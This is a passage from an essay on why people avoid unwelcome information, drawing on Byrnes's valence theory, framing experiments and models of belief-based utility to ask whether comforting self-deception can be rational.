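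Studies of other kinds of news do not have this problem. In an experiment that Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff published in 2017, people could pay to avoid a test for either of two herpes viruses. Three times as many paid to avoid the test for the more feared one. Ganguly and Tasoff also found that people were more likely to pay to learn a lottery result early when the prize was larger, even though they couldn't use the information. Nachum Sicherman and colleagues found that investors logged in to their accounts 9.5% less often after the market fell. This evidence is weaker because some investors may have had no trades to make.

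Surveys suggest a stronger wish for ignorance. In 2017, Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero reported that 85 to 90% of people in Germany and Spain would not want to know about future misfortunes, and that 40 to 70% would rather not know about happy events in advance. But these were hypothetical questions, and real reluctance can be easy to overcome. Rebecca Thornton offered people in rural Malawi money to collect the results of an HIV test. Of those offered nothing, 34% came, and even the smallest payment, a fraction of a day's wages, doubled that share. So small a sum should not usually overcome dread strong enough to outweigh useful medical information.

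### How a brain might score thoughts

In these models, a person weighs how a belief feels against what it leads to. The introduction to Byrnes's *Valence series* (2023) describes a simpler process. A thought comes up, such as opening the window, and another part of the brain gives it a score, which Byrnes calls *valence*. If the score is positive, the thought stays, grows stronger and may set off the movement. If the score is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming the same way while conditions are good and otherwise tumbles in a new direction.

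Valence differs from pleasure. Climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater isn't enjoyable, but the thought of doing it includes being warm afterwards, which gives the thought a positive score. Expected outcomes therefore still matter, because they are part of the thoughts being scored.

An outcome therefore has no single score. Someone may want to go to the gym when she thinks of it as keeping her New Year's resolution, but not when she thinks of the loud, cold, smelly room. Byrnes's second post, *Valence & Normativity*, roughly models a thought's valence as a weighted average of the scores of its parts, with weights that depend on what the person attends to. Suppose keeping the resolution scores 3 and the unpleasant room scores −4. If she gives four fifths of her attention to the resolution, the thought scores 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 and she goes. If she gives four fifths to the room, it scores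 −2.6 and she thinks of something else.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed an effect of this kind in their best-known experiment. In 1981 they asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that the safe programme would "save" 200, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When told that 400 would "die" under it, which is the same outcome, only 22% chose it. The result supports the claim that descriptions affect choices, but theories of framing other than Byrnes's also predict it. Byrnes supports his mechanism largely with everyday examples.

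The mechanism also makes it hard to plan against misfortune, because a negative score may remove a thought before the person acts on it. A person at risk of Huntington's disease might therefore avoid the test because the thought of the clinic never lasts long enough for them to weigh comfort against better planning. Byrnes suggests that people can get round this problem by recasting the aim, for example by thinking about winning a war instead of not losing it. Anxious rumination seems to be a counterexample, since such thoughts are unpleasant and persist. Byrnes attributes it to a separate mechanism, involuntary attention.

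### Selves without fixed rankings

The woman with the alarm clock valued having it across the room at 8. Suppose she gives it that value when she thinks about being on time, but only 4 when she thinks about the cold floor. If she has an even chance of getting up with the clock by the bed, leaving it there is worth 6. Whether she moves the clock then depends on which thought she has, although the outcomes and their probabilities are the same.

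Backward induction can handle part of this. The six o'clock self may rank its options one way if it first notices the blanket and another way if it first remembers its appointment, so tonight's self has to predict what the six o'clock self will think of first. The formula for the value of holding a thought already allows for this. But it also assumes that tonight's self assigns a fixed value to each resulting act, and on Byrnes's account those values depend on how tonight's self is thinking. Dynamic consistency can then fail even without present bias, new information or any lasting change in taste. Everitt and colleagues' proof that a realistic agent protects its original utility function also does not apply if the agent never had one.

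Foreseeing what a later self will want may not affect the present self's choice. Byrnes distinguishes the valence a person imagines having from the valence of her current thought, just as she can imagine being furious while feeling only slightly annoyed. He has never taken cocaine, and although he is sure it would give him intense feelings, the thought of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent. Trying the drug could make the same thought attractive. Hammond's potential addict may find it hard to take the danger seriously before trying the drug, and may change in this way afterward.

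For Byrnes, reflection is only a series of further thoughts, each with its own quick score, so a modeller who uses the scores that remain after careful reflection may not recover stable values. The usual model will describe a person well if she reaches the same ranking whatever order she considers things in. Otherwise, the modeller has to specify what each self attends to before assigning it preferences.

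### Can any choice be irrational?

If payoffs can depend on thoughts, it is hard to find a choice that the theory rules out. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because turning down the climb would be cowardly. These preferences are circular. They are no longer circular if "staying at home" and "staying at home after refusing to climb" count as different outcomes, and the same method can explain away any other inconsistency. Broome concludes that we need limits on which differences can justify a preference, because otherwise requiring consistency rules out nothing.

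Byrnes's central claim is that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence, and he accepts that this should seem "almost tautological". When someone does something she appears to hate, he infers that part of the thought attracted her, perhaps the prospect of getting it over with. He handles exceptions to his averaging model similarly. A person may loathe an armed group but love the thought of fighting it, so he gives "the group as my enemy" its own score. Because he can always add another score, no choice could contradict the theory.

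The usual reply is that these theories still make predictions if they limit what a modeller can assume. In slides on wishful thinking, Leahy (2017) requires both a reason to care about beliefs beyond their accuracy and a constraint on choosing them. Without the constraint, everyone would believe whatever they liked best. Brunnermeier and Parker's theory has both, and they argue that this gives it the discipline that arbitrary beliefs lack. In the job example, the value of comfort and the harm from mistakes fix the bias at 0.1, so we can't choose it to fit what the woman does. The bias also has to shrink if the stakes rise.

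The Huntington's data show that such a prediction can fail. In Oster and colleagues' version of the theory, a person puts her risk at zero until the true risk passes some threshold, and above zero from then on, so the share of people who report no risk should never rise as the true risk rises. Klinowski and Paulsen observe that this share was highest among the people with the most visible symptoms, some of whom reported no risk when their true risk was at least 99%. The theory is therefore testable, but it does not explain some of the most extreme optimism in the data its supporters offer as evidence.

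Testing Byrnes's theory in the same way requires a measure of valence that does not depend on what people choose. His definition of valence may be close to a tautology, but his claim that one brain signal both keeps thoughts in mind and releases actions is factual, and he accepts that someone might dispute it. He also proposes that lowering the valence of every thought would produce something much like depression, and that raising it would produce something much like mania. Caplin lists eye tracking, physiological measures and reports of mood as possible evidence about feelings, but warns that such data are difficult to use.

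Even accurate predictions would not show that the behaviour is rational, because Byrnes explains how people come to act, not whether they should have acted differently. We can still criticise a choice if the person overlooked something she would have cared about had she thought of it. Brunnermeier and Parker's agent likewise chooses sensibly given her beliefs, and benefits from them on average, but those beliefs are false.

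### Comfort as a reason to believe

Suppose a woman will receive the results of a biopsy in a week. If she reads only hopeful stories tonight, she will overestimate her chance of being well by 0.1 until the results arrive. With the numbers from the job example, she will gain 0.02 in comfort and lose 0.01 through worse decisions. The comfort is no evidence that she is well, and she can't come to believe that she is just by noticing that the belief would be pleasant. But tonight's self only has to decide what to read, and tomorrow's comfort is a real consequence of that choice. Philosophers distinguish a reason for believing something from a reason for bringing the belief about. Here the earlier self can have a reason to bring the belief about even though the later self has no reason to believe it.

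A person's plan to mislead her later self fails if the later self remembers why she did it, just as setting a watch ahead does. Brunnermeier and Parker's agent avoids this problem because the bias is unconscious. A woman who deliberately misleads herself also needs a fairly accurate idea of her chances to judge how much optimism is too much, and she then has to keep that knowledge from her successor.

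Her later self may also care about the truth for its own sake. If being wrong has a disvalue of 0.1*x* for her, apart from any bad decisions it causes, the net gain is 0.1*x* − *x*<sup>2</sup> and the best *x* falls to 0.05. If the disvalue is 0.2*x* or more, she should not mislead herself at all. Belief-based utility can count against self-deception as well as for it. An earlier self that gives weight to later selves' values, as Pettigrew recommends, has to give weight to their concern for truth too. It should also consider anyone else who would suffer from its successor's mistakes, such as children who depend on its plans.

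She may be able to get the comfort without a false belief. "Four in five people with this result recover" and "one in five do not" give the same estimate, but the first may be much easier to live with for a week. If Byrnes is right that a thought's score depends on what it draws attention to, tonight's self can help tomorrow's by writing the first sentence on a card. Her decisions won't suffer as long as her later self still prepares for the other possibility. The card can comfort her even if she remembers exactly why she wrote it.
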